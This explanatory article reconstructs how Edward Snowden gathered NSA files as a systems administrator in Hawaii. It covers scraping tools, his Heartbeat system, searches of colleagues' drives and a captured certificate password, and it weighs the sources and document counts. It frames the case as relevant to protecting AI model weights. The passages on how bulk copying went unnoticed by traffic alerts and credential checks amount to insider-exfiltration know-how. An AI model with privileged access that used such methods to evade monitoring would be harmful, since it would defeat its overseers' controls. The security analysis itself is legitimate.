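# How Edward Snowden collected NSA files in Hawaii, and what it shows about administrator access

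## The Hawaii site, Snowden's two jobs and the sources for what he did

Edward Snowden is an American computer specialist who in 2013 gave journalists a large archive of secret files from the National Security Agency (NSA), the US agency that intercepts foreign communications. He gathered the files over about ten months at the agency's site in Hawaii, where he worked as a contractor, first for the computer company Dell and then for Booz Allen Hamilton, a consulting firm that supplies staff to the intelligence agencies. For most of that time he was a systems administrator, someone who runs an organisation's computers and can reach files that ordinary users cannot. Every organisation that keeps valuable files on computers has administrators like this, including developers of AI models. The files they look after include model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone with a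 copy of the weights can run the model.

The fullest official account of what Snowden did is the US House Intelligence Committee's *Review of the Unauthorized Disclosures* (2016), which committee staff compiled over two years. Snowden gave his own account in a memoir, *Permanent Record* (2019). The most useful guide to the memoir's technical claims is *Review of Snowden's book Permanent Record* (2019), a long and mostly unfriendly blog essay that checks them page by page against the committee's text. Everyone who has written about the case at length had some stake in it, so it matters who makes each claim.

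### The tunnel and the new building

NSA Hawaii is one of the agency's regional centres and concentrates on Asia and the Pacific. A watch centre there monitors networks in real time for attacks on US military systems. In January 2012 the agency opened a new building for the site, the Joseph J. Rochefort Building near Wahiawa, and most of the staff moved in. According to the House Intelligence Committee, Snowden and other technical support workers remained in the Kunia "tunnel", an underground facility built for aircraft assembly during the Second World War. The tunnel was a twenty-minute drive from the new building.

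Contractors ran many of the site's computers. The NSA began handing routine computing to private companies in 2001 so that its own employees could concentrate on intelligence, and by Snowden's time a contract called AXISS covered technical support at its field sites. Snowden joined Perot Systems in 2009, the year Dell bought it, and in Hawaii Dell was a subcontractor to CACI International. The NSA employee who managed the field contracts worked in Washington.

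### Clearance, need to know and an administrator's reach

The government grants a security clearance if investigators find nothing disqualifying in an applicant's past. The clearance covers information up to a given level, such as Top Secret. Under a separate rule called need to know, someone with a Top Secret clearance should see only the Top Secret material their job requires.

Snowden repeatedly passed security vetting, though the committee's account suggests the vetting was weak. He obtained a Top Secret clearance in 2005. In March 2009 the NSA looked him up in a shared clearance database, found nothing against him and approved his access the following week. The CIA, his previous employer, later turned him away because of an entry in the same database, the details of which are redacted. That refusal came before he arrived in Hawaii, where the NSA let him administer its servers. A routine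 reinvestigation in 2011 also found nothing derogatory, but the government's counterintelligence office later called it incomplete because the investigators had never spoken to his CIA supervisors.

The need-to-know rule is harder to apply to administrators. They usually work through a privileged account, a login with powers beyond an ordinary user's, such as reading other people's files or changing settings. They need those powers to move, back up and repair files whose contents have nothing to do with their job. The same powers mean that an administrator's mistake can affect many users. In June 2012, according to the committee, Snowden installed a software patch that crashed a group of classified servers, and several NSA sites lost access to the network.

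Snowden has described an example of the problem with need to know. In a podcast interview of October 2019, which *Review of Snowden's book Permanent Record* summarises, he said he had helped a neighbouring team in Hawaii with "dirty word searches". These look for terms that reveal that a document is on a system with too low a classification. One search found a draft of a highly restricted report on STELLARWIND, the warrantless surveillance programme that President George W. Bush had started after the attacks of September 2001. Someone from the office of the NSA's inspector general had left it on a lower-security system. Snowden's task was to delete it, but he read all of it first. He is the only source for this story, but nothing in it required a technical trick. He had no need to know what the report said, but he had the clearance to read it, and his work included cleaning up misplaced secret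 documents.

The files he took came from two networks. NSANet is the NSA's internal network, where its offices keep their web pages, shared folders and reports. JWICS is a Top Secret network that the US intelligence agencies share, and through it a user in Hawaii could reach pages that other agencies had posted. (The committee spells the name out as "Joint Warfighter Information Computer System"; the usual form is Joint Worldwide Intelligence Communications System.)

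Much of Snowden's daily work concerned SharePoint, a Microsoft product that organisations use to run internal websites for storing and sharing documents. A SharePoint server holds the files, and its settings determine which users may open them. The House Intelligence Committee reports that part of his work for Dell was moving large numbers of files between SharePoint servers for the staff in Hawaii. In his memoir, Snowden describes himself as the sole employee of the site's Office of Information Sharing. Under both descriptions, copying files in bulk was a normal part of his job. The committee adds in a footnote that he had authority to transfer large quantities of data on the network, but not to remove data in order to disclose it. The limit therefore depended on his purpose, which could not be determined from the number of files moving between two servers.

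### The sequence of events

| Date | Event | Who gives the date |
|---|---|---|
| End of March 2012 | Snowden moves to Hawaii as a systems administrator for Dell | House Intelligence Committee |
| 12 July 2012 | Mass downloading begins | House Intelligence Committee, citing an NSA timeline |
| Late August 2012 | He requests a new workstation: an ordinary desktop computer, with its own disk and ports, for use as if it were a screen-only terminal | House Intelligence Committee |
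| 1 December 2012 | He first contacts a journalist, Glenn Greenwald | *Review of Snowden's book Permanent Record*; the committee has "early December" |
| 30 March 2013 | He starts as an analyst for Booz Allen Hamilton | *Review of Snowden's book Permanent Record*; the committee has "late March" |
| 19 May 2013 | He leaves for Hong Kong, four days after asking for unpaid medical leave | House Intelligence Committee |
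| 5 June 2013 | Greenwald publishes the first story in *The Guardian* | House Intelligence Committee |

Snowden began downloading files in the summer of 2012, but the sources disagree on the exact date. *Review of Snowden's book Permanent Record* puts it around 1 August, citing the committee, but the committee's text gives 12 July, in a partly redacted sentence. The committee's summary puts the start two weeks after a manager reprimanded Snowden over an angry e-mail about the failed patch, but the e-mail of reprimand is dated 22 June, twenty days before 12 July.

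Snowden administered systems for Dell until March 2013, then moved to Booz Allen as an analyst in the watch centre, where he studied foreign networks and hostile hackers. People often confuse the two jobs and call him a Booz Allen administrator, because he worked for Booz Allen when the story broke and had been a systems administrator before. Garrow, in *The man who exposed the watchers*, describes Snowden as a "computer systems engineer" when he revealed himself on 9 June 2013, which fits the Dell job much better than the one he held by then.

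The other mistake is to date the collection to 2013, and Snowden's early statements contributed to it. He told the *South China Morning Post* in June 2013 that he had taken the Booz Allen post because it gave him access to lists of machines the NSA had hacked. In a German television interview in January 2014, he said his "breaking point" was the testimony James Clapper, the Director of National Intelligence, gave Congress in March 2013. By then, on the committee's dates, he had been downloading for eight months. Snowden largely concedes the earlier start in his memoir, where he writes that he went looking for evidence of mass surveillance after he reached Hawaii in 2012. He also writes that nearly all the documents he later disclosed came to him through Heartbeat, a document-gathering system he says he built with his boss's approval while at Dell.

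Both Snowden and his accusers say he did the bulk copying while he was an administrator. If he had instead collected the files during a few weeks as an analyst in 2013, the case would mainly raise questions about how much analysts may see, rather than about administrator access.

### How far to trust the House review

The committee called its work "a review, not an investigation". Its staff requested hundreds of documents, attended dozens of briefings and visited both of Snowden's workplaces. To avoid disrupting a possible prosecution, they did not interview Snowden or anyone else the Justice Department had listed as a possible witness. They did not interview his co-workers and supervisors either, but spoke to officials who had read reports of interviews with them. The committee reports that colleagues found Snowden "arrogant" or "squirrelly", but its staff got this from an NSA lawyer who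 had read the written reports of those interviews.

The committee's account of the copying is better supported. Its footnotes mostly cite an October 2014 NSA paper on the methods Snowden used to remove documents, and one mentions forensic work that allowed the agency to reconstruct what he did. Computer logs are stronger evidence than third-hand recollections. Still, the NSA decided what to hand over, and it had an obvious interest in emphasizing Snowden's deceit over its own lapses. The committee nevertheless wrote that the arrangement of Snowden's workstation had opened a "loophole", and that some of the agency's repairs were still unfinished in 2016. Findings like these are probably the most reliable in the report, because they embarrass the agency that supplied the evidence.

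The House Intelligence Committee finished its review in September 2016 and released a short summary. That December, it announced the publication of the full text, with redactions, after a declassification review. The Intercept, whose co-founders Greenwald and Laura Poitras had received Snowden's files, observed that much of the explanation of how he took the information remained secret. An especially unfortunate redaction comes right after the committee's description of Snowden's scraping tools, which are programs that download many pages or files automatically. Readers cannot tell whether the committee knew of Heartbeat, or what it made of Snowden's claim to have had permission.

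Most of the published criticism concerns other matters. Barton Gellman, who reported on the files for *The Washington Post*, replied to the summary in an essay for The Century Foundation. He examined six claims the committee had offered as proof that Snowden was a habitual liar, and judged four of them plainly false and a fifth hard to believe. For instance, the committee wrote that Snowden never obtained a high-school equivalency diploma, but Gellman had seen the test report and gave the diploma's number. The committee also attributed Snowden's Army discharge to shin splints, but his Army papers record stress fractures in both legs. In the full text, the committee partly concedes both points, but only in footnotes. Gellman disclosed that he had received the classified archive and was writing a book about it.

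Other critics challenged the committee's claims about Snowden's motive and loyalty. The Federation of American Scientists (2016) also pointed out the errors, but it relied on Gellman's analysis, so it is not an independent check. Common Dreams (2016) objected that the committee alleged contact with Russian intelligence without evidence and ignored Snowden's public criticism of the Russian government. In emptywheel's *Why Is HPSCI's Snowden Report So Inexcusably Shitty?*, the national-security blogger Marcy Wheeler questioned an NSA training officer's story about Snowden failing a surveillance-law course. The officer wrote the story down only after Snowden claimed to have raised concerns internally. Even if all these objections are correct, they don't undermine the account of the copying. But they show that the committee was careless with facts it could have checked, which is a reason for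 caution about claims for which it names no source.

Fewer criticisms concern the method of collection. When the full text of the committee's report appeared, Wheeler went through it page by page in emptywheel's *Working Thread*. She noted that, by Snowden's account, the downloads the committee dates to July 2012 were part of transferring documents for his job. If he is right, 12 July was the start of an assignment, and the theft began at some later point that nobody has identified. The public record can't settle this, because logs would show files moving in either case. Wheeler also pointed out that wget, one of the two scraping tools, was on the network because connections were unreliable. The committee agrees that administrators had legitimate uses for the tools.

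The number of documents is also in dispute. The committee writes throughout that Snowden "removed" 1.5 million documents. Gellman quoted two senior officials who had been more careful. Keith Alexander, then director of the NSA, said the agency could count only "what he touched, what he may have downloaded", and Michael Flynn, then head of the Defense Intelligence Agency, said "we assume that he took" everything within reach. Techdirt's *House Intel Committee Says Snowden's Not A Whistleblower* (2016) went further and argued that the figure counts documents Snowden moved as part of his job. The figure is best read as an upper limit on what Snowden took, and as good evidence of how much one administrator could reach.

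Gellman also doubted that Snowden had stolen the answers to an NSA employment test, because someone with his experience would hardly have needed them. According to the committee's full text, Snowden found the test among documents he had already taken. The footnote leads to a magazine article that quotes the NSA's deputy director, so the claim depends on the agency's own public statement.

### The memoir, the press and Gellman's book

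Snowden wrote *Permanent Record* while facing criminal charges in the United States, so he had reason to defend himself in it. The book is most persuasive where he admits things that reflect badly on him. He says he went searching before he had found any wrongdoing, and he calls sharing his growing collection with colleagues "the perfect cover" for gathering more.

The committee accuses Snowden of obtaining co-workers' credentials (passwords or other proof of identity to a computer) and searching their personal network drives. According to *Review of Snowden's book Permanent Record*, he ignores both accusations. He doesn't mention the scraping tools in the book either, although he said in a video appearance in August 2019 that he "wrote some scrapers". These omissions alone don't prove anything, since a defendant has good reason to stay quiet about colleagues, whether to protect them or himself.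 But because the memoir doesn't address the accusations, it can't be used to rebut them.

The press accounts of 2013 and 2014 are earlier and less well supported, because most of the officials who talked to reporters about the breach did so anonymously. The best-known example is a Reuters report of November 2013 that Snowden had persuaded perhaps as many as 25 colleagues to give him their logins and passwords. Snowden denied it in an online chat two months later. The committee's 2016 reference to "several" co-workers is partial confirmation at best, though the blog essay treats it as confirmation. The committee was citing an NSA briefing of July 2013, and Reuters' unnamed sources may have been passing on the results of the same inquiry. The committee's account therefore makes the basic claim only somewhat more credible, and it does not support the figure of 25.

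Gellman's book is the nearest thing to an independent reconstruction. He depended on Snowden for documents and interviews, and he was not a neutral party because he had received the files. But he also interviewed Richard Ledgett, the NSA's deputy director (Gellman, 2020, *Excerpts from Dark Mirror*), and he refused when Snowden wanted the *Post* to publish a cryptographic signature that would have helped Snowden seek asylum. Gellman said in a *Fresh Air* interview that Snowden had approached Greenwald first because he wanted an all-in defender, and had come to Gellman late.

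Gellman also caught Snowden overstating what he had done. Bookforum's *Meet Me in Moscow* recounts that Snowden told Gellman he had wiretapped the internet communications of congressional leaders and the Supreme Court. Gellman established that Snowden had only called up some of Nancy Pelosi's e-mails, by entering her public address into an NSA search tool. Reviewers noticed that Gellman kept his distance from Snowden. The Christian Science Monitor's *Edward Snowden arouses little sympathy in 'Dark Mirror'* (2020) found the portrait unflinching, and Michigan Public's *In 'Dark Mirror,' Reporter Concludes* (2020) thought the book the most detailed and balanced treatment of the disclosures. Gellman (2020), in *Dark mirror*, gives a whole chapter to Heartbeat, the system that Snowden's claim to have copied files with permission depends on.

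## Bulk copying with scraping tools and the Heartbeat system

According to the House Intelligence Committee, Snowden gathered files on the NSA's networks by several methods, none of which took advanced computer skills. He began with two scraping tools already available to administrators on the classified networks. Snowden's account centres on Heartbeat, a system he says he built openly to keep the Hawaii site supplied with documents. If both accounts describe the same copying, his employer had approved much of it and he broke the rules only when he took the files away; otherwise, he was breaking them from the first download.

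### How the scraping tools worked

The tools were wget, a free program that downloads files in response to typed commands, and DownThemAll, an add-on for the Firefox browser. Both help people download large numbers of files over slow or unstable connections. Instead of opening and saving five hundred web pages by hand, someone can give a scraping tool a list of addresses and it will download them all without further attention.

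The committee writes that Snowden gave the tools lists of addresses and sometimes wrote simple scripts to generate the lists. It gives the example of a set of NSA pages numbered in order. A script can produce every address in such a series, including those of pages its author has never seen. According to a footnote in the committee's report, the total of 1.5 million documents leaves out 374,000 blank ones that Snowden downloaded from an Army message system. These may be a result of this method, since a person choosing documents by eye would hardly save that many empty ones, but a program working through a list would.

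Two years before the committee finished, anonymous officials told The New York Times that Snowden had used a different kind of scraping tool, a web crawler (Sanger and Schmitt, 2014, *Snowden Used Low-Cost Tool to Best N.S.A.*). A crawler copies a starting page, follows the links on it, and does the same on each linked page. Unless its operator sets limits, it will try to copy everything it can reach. Snowden appeared to have specified which subjects it should look for and how many links deep it should go.

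A downloader that works from a list reaches only the addresses on that list. A crawler follows links, so it can find pages its operator didn't know existed, though it misses any page that nothing links to. The NSA's internal wikis, shared reference pages that analysts and operatives wrote, suited a crawler because they linked to so much other material. Sanger and Schmitt report that wiki material is prominent in the files Snowden took.

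Both kinds of program run under the user's login and can fetch whatever that login can open, so they don't have to get around any access rule. Officials told Sanger and Schmitt that the NSA had put relatively little of its information into compartments, which only selected people can open. Snowden could therefore reach unencrypted files on subjects as different as Americans' phone records and the intercepted communications of the German chancellor, Angela Merkel.

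The officials declined to say which crawler Snowden had used or whether he had written some of it himself. The article describes wget as less powerful than Snowden's tool, but the committee names wget as one of the tools he used. These accounts may conflict less than they seem to, because wget can also follow links if the user tells it to. The committee is probably right about the tools' names, because the NSA paper it relied on is dated eight months after the newspaper report.

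The sources also disagree about how selective Snowden was. Sanger and Schmitt describe searches by subject, but the committee writes that he downloaded "all information" from internal NSA networks and from the classified web pages of other agencies. The committee stresses that the tools did not single out material about privacy or civil liberties, which supports its argument that he was no whistleblower. But indiscriminate copying also weakens a more serious suspicion, that he was looking for military secrets. Clapper, the intelligence director, had said that Snowden's search terms yielded a disproportionate number of documents about US military operations, while Snowden denied that he was after military information. If he took everything he could reach, he would have collected many military documents without searching for them.

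### Snowden's account of Heartbeat

According to Snowden's memoir, as summarised in *Review of Snowden's book Permanent Record*, he wrote scripts to automate much of his routine work and used the time he saved to look through "readboards", digital bulletin boards where each NSA site posted news. He soon began saving whatever interested him. After a complaint that he had exceeded his storage quota, he decided to share the collection with his colleagues, which gave him a reason to have it and to add to it.

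He then got his boss's approval for an automated readboard that would continually scan NSANet, JWICS and the CIA and FBI networks for new documents. He called it Heartbeat because it "took the pulse" of the intelligence agencies. Heartbeat copied whole documents, whereas an ordinary news reader gathers only titles, short descriptions and links to the originals. He says he wanted full copies on the island so that staff could keep working if a power failure or cyberattack cut the site's fibre-optic connection to NSA headquarters.

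This reason for building the system is believable. Hawaii is a long way from Maryland, and a watch centre that defends military networks needs its reference material during an attack. Snowden says he had built a comparable system, EPICSHELTER, in Japan, where he worked for the NSA before Hawaii. It scanned the files at the agency's sites and sent headquarters copies of any that headquarters lacked. But no original documents about EPICSHELTER have become public, and *Review of Snowden's book Permanent Record* suggests that it covered less than the memoir implies. EPICSHELTER therefore adds little independent support for Snowden's account of Heartbeat.

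If Heartbeat worked as he describes, it was itself a serious weakness. It gathered documents from several agencies' networks in one place, where the person who ran it could read them all. Snowden no longer had to look for files, because new ones arrived every day. He needed his boss's approval to run the system, which was a control of sorts, but his boss could judge only the purpose he knew about. Snowden admits in the memoir that sharing documents with colleagues was also cover for his own search, and it's hard to imagine he mentioned this when he asked for approval.

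### Whether the two accounts describe the same copying

Both accounts describe automated copying in 2012, while Snowden worked for Dell, and both include pages from other agencies as well as the NSA. Snowden's 2019 remark that he "wrote some scrapers" fits either account. But in the legible passages, the committee doesn't mention a shared system or a supervisor's approval. It writes that Snowden first saved the files on his personal network drive, an odd place for a service meant for the whole site.

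The accounts could fit together in at least three ways. Heartbeat may have used the scraping tools to collect its files. A script could have run wget every night with a fresh list of addresses. Snowden may instead have used the tools in the months before Heartbeat, when he was saving files from the readboards on his own initiative. Or he may have run a private download alongside the official one and left it out of his book.

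The storage details slightly favour the idea that the scraping came before Heartbeat. In both accounts, files pile up in Snowden's own storage space until someone remarks on it, and in the memoir this happens before he asks for approval. If the scraping did come first, the downloads that the committee dates to July 2012 were a private collection that later grew into an approved system. This is a guess from limited evidence, though, and a single e-mail approving Heartbeat could disprove it.

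The answer may be in the redacted text that follows the committee's description of the scraping tools. Some of its footnotes are still legible. One refers to a fuller description of the files Snowden removed, another cites the NSA's paper on his methods, and a third cites an interview with an NSA security official. The redacted text therefore probably concerns what he collected and how, but the footnotes don't show whether it mentions Heartbeat.

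A shorter redaction may matter more. When a colleague asked Snowden about the amount of data on his drive, he said he was doing a task for NSA networks, but the description of that task is redacted. If it describes a system for gathering documents, the NSA had evidence of something like Heartbeat at least three years before Snowden published his memoir.

If the two accounts match, that changes which controls could have stopped Snowden. If he had permission to gather the files, a rule against unauthorised downloading would not have applied, and the NSA's only chance was to stop him from taking them out of the building. Proof of a match would still not clear him, because by his own description his boss approved a system that gave staff in Hawaii access to documents, and nobody approved removing them.

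### How unusual the tools were

Officials told Sanger and Schmitt that people at the NSA almost never used web crawlers on its internal systems. They could not explain why such software on a highly classified system had not exposed Snowden. The House Intelligence Committee makes the tools sound much more ordinary, since it accepts that administrators had legitimate uses for them.

These statements are partly compatible. An organisation can keep a program on its network that few people use, and an administrator at a distant site with poor connections would need a bulk downloader more often than someone at headquarters. But if the agency allowed administrators to have wget and DownThemAll, finding either program on the network would not have been a sign of wrongdoing, though the way Snowden used them might have been.

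The committee's version, which comes from the NSA, makes the agency look better, because staff have a better excuse for overlooking a standard tool than an exotic one. But the committee names the programs and cites a paper on the methods, whereas the officials of 2014 were anonymous, would not identify the software and spoke while at least four investigations were under way. The committee is the better source on whether administrators were allowed to have the tools, but the only evidence of how often anyone used them is the officials' statements.

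Chelsea Manning, an Army private, had already used wget to download the large batches of military and diplomatic files that she gave to WikiLeaks in 2010. Sanger and Schmitt write that the case led the State Department, the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies to change how they handled secret information. Yet wget was still available to administrators on the NSA's networks in 2012.

Removing wget would probably have achieved little, because Snowden could write scripts and a short script can do the tool's basic work. A ban would have delayed him by perhaps an afternoon and inconvenienced every administrator with an unreliable connection. A limit on how many files one account could fetch, or from how many places, would have been harder to get around, but an administrator with a legitimate need for bulk transfers would have needed an exemption.

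Richard Bejtlich, chief security strategist at the security company FireEye, told Sanger and Schmitt that the NSA, like most organisations, assumed that anyone already inside was supposed to be there. He did not think this explained why the agency was so relaxed about excessive activity. Officials blamed the Hawaii site, which did not yet have the activity monitoring used at headquarters.

### The cover his job gave him

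The committee's more specific explanation is that the quantities Snowden copied did not trigger any NSA alerts for abnormal network traffic because his job already involved bulk transfers between SharePoint servers. Detecting unusual volume depends on an estimate of the usual volume, which was already very high for an administrator assigned to move files.

Snowden's assigned transfers only partly concealed his collection. Moving files between SharePoint servers doesn't require an administrator to download another agency's web pages or keep the results on a personal drive. Checking where the files came from and where they went could have distinguished his collection from his assigned transfers, even if the volumes were identical. Heartbeat would have removed much of this difference. Once he had approval for a system that copied from JWICS and the CIA's network, downloading from those places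 was part of his job too, and only the use of a personal drive would still have looked wrong.

According to the House Intelligence Committee, a fellow systems administrator noticed at some point in 2012 that Snowden's personal drive held significantly more data than most other employees' drives, and asked him what he was doing. The committee concedes that the task Snowden named was consistent with his job responsibilities. The readable parts of its report don't mention any follow-up. The committee's staff heard the story from an NSA attorney, not from the colleague, so the details may have changed in the retelling.

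The complaint about Snowden's storage quota in his memoir could be his account of the same incident. Officials told Sanger and Schmitt that Snowden had been "challenged a few times". At least once, he gave the legitimate-sounding explanation that he was doing routine network maintenance, which could include backing up systems and moving information to local servers. The three versions may describe one conversation or several, but the people who questioned him seem to have accepted his explanations.

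The colleague asked a good question without any special software, but a fellow administrator had no easy way to test the answer. Administrators often leave large collections of files in odd places while they move or repair something, and only the person who assigned the work can say whether a collection is part of it. Even asking Snowden's boss might not have helped. If the boss had approved Heartbeat, the boss would presumably have confirmed that Snowden was supposed to be gathering documents.

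### When the copying became unauthorised

The committee describes the mass downloading that began on 12 July 2012 as unauthorised from the start. It uses the date to argue that Snowden acted out of resentment over his reprimand, and that Clapper's testimony the following March can't have been his breaking point. The argument about Clapper is sound, but the one about resentment depends entirely on how soon the downloading followed the reprimand. The gap was as long as forty days if the later start date in *Review of Snowden's book Permanent Record* is right.

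By Snowden's account, the July downloads may have been part of his job. He says his search for abuses began "not with the copying of documents, but with the reading of them".

Neither side gives a date for when Snowden first removed files. The committee's date of 12 July is for copying within the NSA's networks, but its report contains some clues about when removal began. In late August, Snowden requested the workstation that the committee says gave him a loophole to exploit. In September, he took an NSA employment test after finding the answers, the committee writes, among documents he had already taken off the networks. If so, he was removing files within three months of the first mass download. But that account comes from the NSA itself, so September is only a tentative latest date for when removal began.

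Snowden first contacted Greenwald in early December and asked for an encryption key so that he could send documents securely. By then, at the latest, he was planning to give files to a journalist, whatever his boss had approved. Any innocent period of copying therefore lasted less than five months, and perhaps only a few weeks.

### How many documents he accessed, removed and handed over

Published figures for the number of documents range from a few hundred to 1.77 million, mainly because they cover different things. The most useful official breakdown is in *Snowden's impact being reassessed*, a June 2014 opinion column in the Lawrence Journal-World that draws on an interview with Clapper and on an unnamed senior intelligence official. Electrospaces (2019), a blog post, collects the figures journalists have given for the archive they received.

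| Number of documents | What it counts | Who gives it |
|---|---|---|
| About 1.7 million | Files Snowden accessed | Intelligence officials at a House hearing, as reported by Sanger and Schmitt |
| About 1.5 million | Files he removed from NSANet and JWICS | House Intelligence Committee |
| About 200,000 | Files that the government believed he or his associates had given to the media | Unnamed official in the Lawrence Journal-World |
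| More than 50,000 | Files in the main archive he gave to Barton Gellman and Laura Poitras | Gellman's book, as reported by Electrospaces |
| Fewer than 1,500 | Files that the press had published or referred to by 19 August 2016 | Calculated from the House Intelligence Committee's "less than one-tenth of one percent" |

Reporters and officials have often confused these categories. Sanger and Schmitt wrote that Snowden had "accessed" roughly 1.7 million files. A day later, Democracy Now!'s *Snowden Used Cheap Software to Take NSA Docs* (2014) reported that his crawler had "automatically downloaded" that many. Clapper was more careful in his testimony to Congress that month. emptywheel's *James Clapper Confirms NSA Engages in Domestic Surveillance* (2014) quotes him admitting that "we don't really know the full extent" of the disclosures and referring to what Snowden "might potentially have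 taken". Techdirt's *James Clapper Admits What Everyone's Been Saying For Months* (2014) found the same confusion in accounts of a Pentagon damage report. NSA supporters cited the report as evidence that Snowden had done staggering harm, but according to Techdirt, "staggering" described how many documents he had been able to reach.

An access log can record which account requested a file and when. If a program made the request under Snowden's login, the entry would carry his name even though he may never have looked at the file. Experts made this point to Sanger and Schmitt about documents marked as "accessed" by him. The log also doesn't record what happened to the copy afterwards. A crawler may save a page or only use it to find further links, and a saved file may stay on an internal drive and never leave the building.

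Investigators would have to examine the drives where Snowden stored his collection to find out what he kept. They would also need records from the machine on which he copied files to removable media, which would show what he took away. No NSA record could show what he did with the files after that. Electrospaces reports, for example, that he mailed backup copies of the archive to four people on 10 May 2013, before he left Hawaii. The public did not learn of these packages until 2017.

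To improve on the count of files accessed, the agencies pieced together a replica of the top-secret files as they had stood at the time, according to the Lawrence Journal-World. The senior official said this had lowered the estimate from 1.77 million documents to about 1.5 million. Clapper explained that "a lot of what he looked at, he couldn't pull down". The official still said only that Snowden had probably downloaded the 1.5 million documents, and that their whereabouts were unknown.

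In 2016 the House Intelligence Committee stated without qualification that Snowden had removed the files. It cited an NSA summary paper from January 2015, so the agency may have found better evidence by then. But the unredacted text doesn't describe any such evidence, and showing that he probably downloaded the files inside the network doesn't show that he took them to Hong Kong on a memory card.

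Snowden disputes the number. He told Wired in 2014, in an interview quoted in Truthdig's *Surveillance, Spying Practices Have Brought U.S. to 'Brink of the Abyss'*, that he had tried to leave a trail so investigators could tell the documents he copied and took from those he had only touched. He wanted to show that he was a whistleblower and not a spy, and to give the government time to limit the damage. In his view, the NSA missed the trail in its audit and reported every file he had touched, when he had taken far fewer.

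This claim suits him, and he has not said publicly what the trail consisted of. The 2014 downward revision supports it only modestly. Officials concluded that he had looked at more than he took, but the reduction was about 15 percent, which is too small to fit "far fewer".

The number he handed over is smaller and somewhat better established, because the recipients could count the files. Gellman describes an encrypted 8-gigabyte archive of more than 50,000 documents, organised in folders. Greenwald, Poitras and Ewen MacAskill of *The Guardian* received additional files in Hong Kong. MacAskill recalled that his memory stick alone held tens of thousands of documents, though many may have duplicated the main archive. Gellman also reports that Snowden prepared another encrypted container of files he had not had time to organise, then changed his mind and destroyed the key.

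Alexander, the NSA's director, estimated in November 2013 that Snowden had exposed between 50,000 and 200,000 documents. Electrospaces judges that Greenwald, who called the figure of 1.5 million "pure fabrication", could probably have accepted this range. The NSA and the journalists rarely agree so closely in this case. Even at the top of the range, about 1.3 million of the documents that the committee counts as removed are unaccounted for. Snowden may have destroyed them, or they may never have left the NSA's networks.

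The uncertainty created work for the government whichever explanation is right. The Defense Department reviewed all 1.5 million documents as a precaution, while the intelligence agencies assessed the damage from only a small subset. The committee objected that the agencies had no plans to assess most of the rest. An organisation that can't show which files an administrator took has to either treat every file the administrator could access as taken or accept that it may have missed some.

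The number of published documents mostly reflects what journalists decided to print. Gellman told Fresh Air that he didn't raise most of what he withheld with the government, because he obviously shouldn't publish things like photographs of clandestine personnel. The Intercept (2016) wrote that many documents of legitimate public interest were still unpublished, and began releasing the NSA's internal newsletter, *SIDtoday*, in bulk. It had released 2,148 editions by May 2019. That is more than a tenth of one percent of 1.5 million, so the committee's figure is out of date, although the published share is still tiny.

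## Colleagues' credentials and personal drives

The scraping tools could fetch only what Snowden's own login could open. The House Intelligence Committee also accuses him of searching other employees' storage space and using colleagues' credentials to reach files his own login could not open. Unnamed officials told NBC News in August 2013 that he had used other people's user profiles. The evidence varies in strength, from a colleague's admission to the FBI to an official's remark about what an administrator could have done.

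### Searches of other employees' drives

A personal network drive is an employee's own storage area on a shared server. Other ordinary users can't open it, but administrators usually can.

According to the committee, Snowden searched these drives after his first bulk downloads. He used his administrator's privileges to search them and copy what he found, which went beyond the access his job required. The declassified text leaves out how many people's drives he searched. In its summary, the committee accuses him of infringing the privacy of "thousands" of employees and contractors, but this isn't necessarily a count of drives. The accusation appears alongside a claim that he removed the personal details of thousands of people, and a few personnel lists could hold that many names.

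Some of the drives belonged to people involved in deciding whether to hire him. The committee writes that he searched them for personnel files and records about promotions and hiring. It doesn't identify the job, but it may have been one at Tailored Access Operations, the NSA's hacking unit. Snowden spent several months from the summer of 2012 applying to become an NSA employee, and the unit offered him a post that he thought paid too little. Reading a hiring panel's files has no obvious connection with looking for evidence of mass surveillance, the purpose Snowden gives in his memoir.

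The committee cites an NSA document from March 2016, titled "Number of Personal Network Drives Searched", for this accusation. If the agency could count the drives, it probably used computer records. Those should be fairly reliable here, because searches Snowden made with his own administrator powers would normally appear under his own account. But the NSA seems to have written the document for the committee nearly three years after he left, and it isn't public, so nobody outside the government has been able to check the accusation. It is still probably true, since it is specific and describes something an administrator could ordinarily do.

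Snowden's work also gave him a reason to handle restricted files. GBH's *Officials* (2013), an NPR report, quotes officials who said that part of his job was to move especially sensitive documents on the NSA's intranet somewhere more secure. His supervisors didn't realise that he was also copying them.

If a file is encrypted and only its owner holds the key, an administrator can move it and back it up but can't read it. Snowden noticed during his earlier posting in Japan that the NSA "hardly bothered to encrypt anything", according to a passage of his memoir quoted in *Review of Snowden's book Permanent Record*. But if every drive is encrypted this way, an owner who loses the key loses the files, and nobody can search the drives for secrets saved in the wrong place, which Snowden says was one of his tasks in Hawaii.

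### The certificate and the captured password

The best evidence about credentials is Bauman's *Congressional Notification* (2014), a short memorandum that the NSA's director of legislative affairs sent to staff of the House Judiciary Committee on 10 February 2014. On 18 June 2013, nine days after Snowden revealed himself, an NSA civilian employee admitted to FBI agents that he had let Snowden use his Public Key Infrastructure (PKI) certificate to reach classified information on NSANet. He knew this access "had been denied" to Snowden. At Snowden's request, he also typed the certificate's password at Snowden's terminal. Snowden captured the password without the employee's knowledge, and Bauman wrote that this gave Snowden "even greater access".

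The NSA suspended the employee's access to its most sensitive information, revoked his clearance on 20 November 2013 and proposed to dismiss him. He resigned on 10 January 2014. An active-duty member of the military and a contractor had also lost access to NSA information and buildings in August 2013. Bauman left any further penalty to their employers and did not describe what either of them had done.

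A certificate makes a stolen password much less useful. Anyone who learns an ordinary password can log in as its owner. A certificate is a digital document that links an employee's name to a cryptographic key, and the employee holds a matching secret key. To log in, the employee's computer uses the secret key to answer a mathematical challenge from the server. The secret key never crosses the network, so someone who intercepts the exchange can't reuse it to log in. The password unlocks the secret key, so a thief would need both. Braun (2014), in *NSA*, an Associated Press report on the memorandum, reasonably called what the employee had shared a "digital key".

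However strong the cryptography is, the server can check only that the right key is present and unlocked, not who is using it. If the owner unlocks the key and lets a colleague take over, the server treats the colleague as the owner. Typing the password on a colleague's machine is even riskier, because whoever controls the machine may be able to record the password and use it after the owner leaves. Bauman did not explain how Snowden captured the password.

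He also did not explain how Snowden could have used the certificate again, and the password would have been useless without it. Venafi's *Exceeding Authorized Access*, a blog post by a company that sells protection for keys and certificates, draws on the memoir's description of NSA staff carrying their keys on tokens that double as identity badges. If the Hawaii site worked this way, Snowden would have needed the employee's badge each time. If the key was an ordinary file, he could have kept a copy, and an administrator who can open personal drives would have a good chance of finding one. The public record doesn't show which kind of key the employee had.

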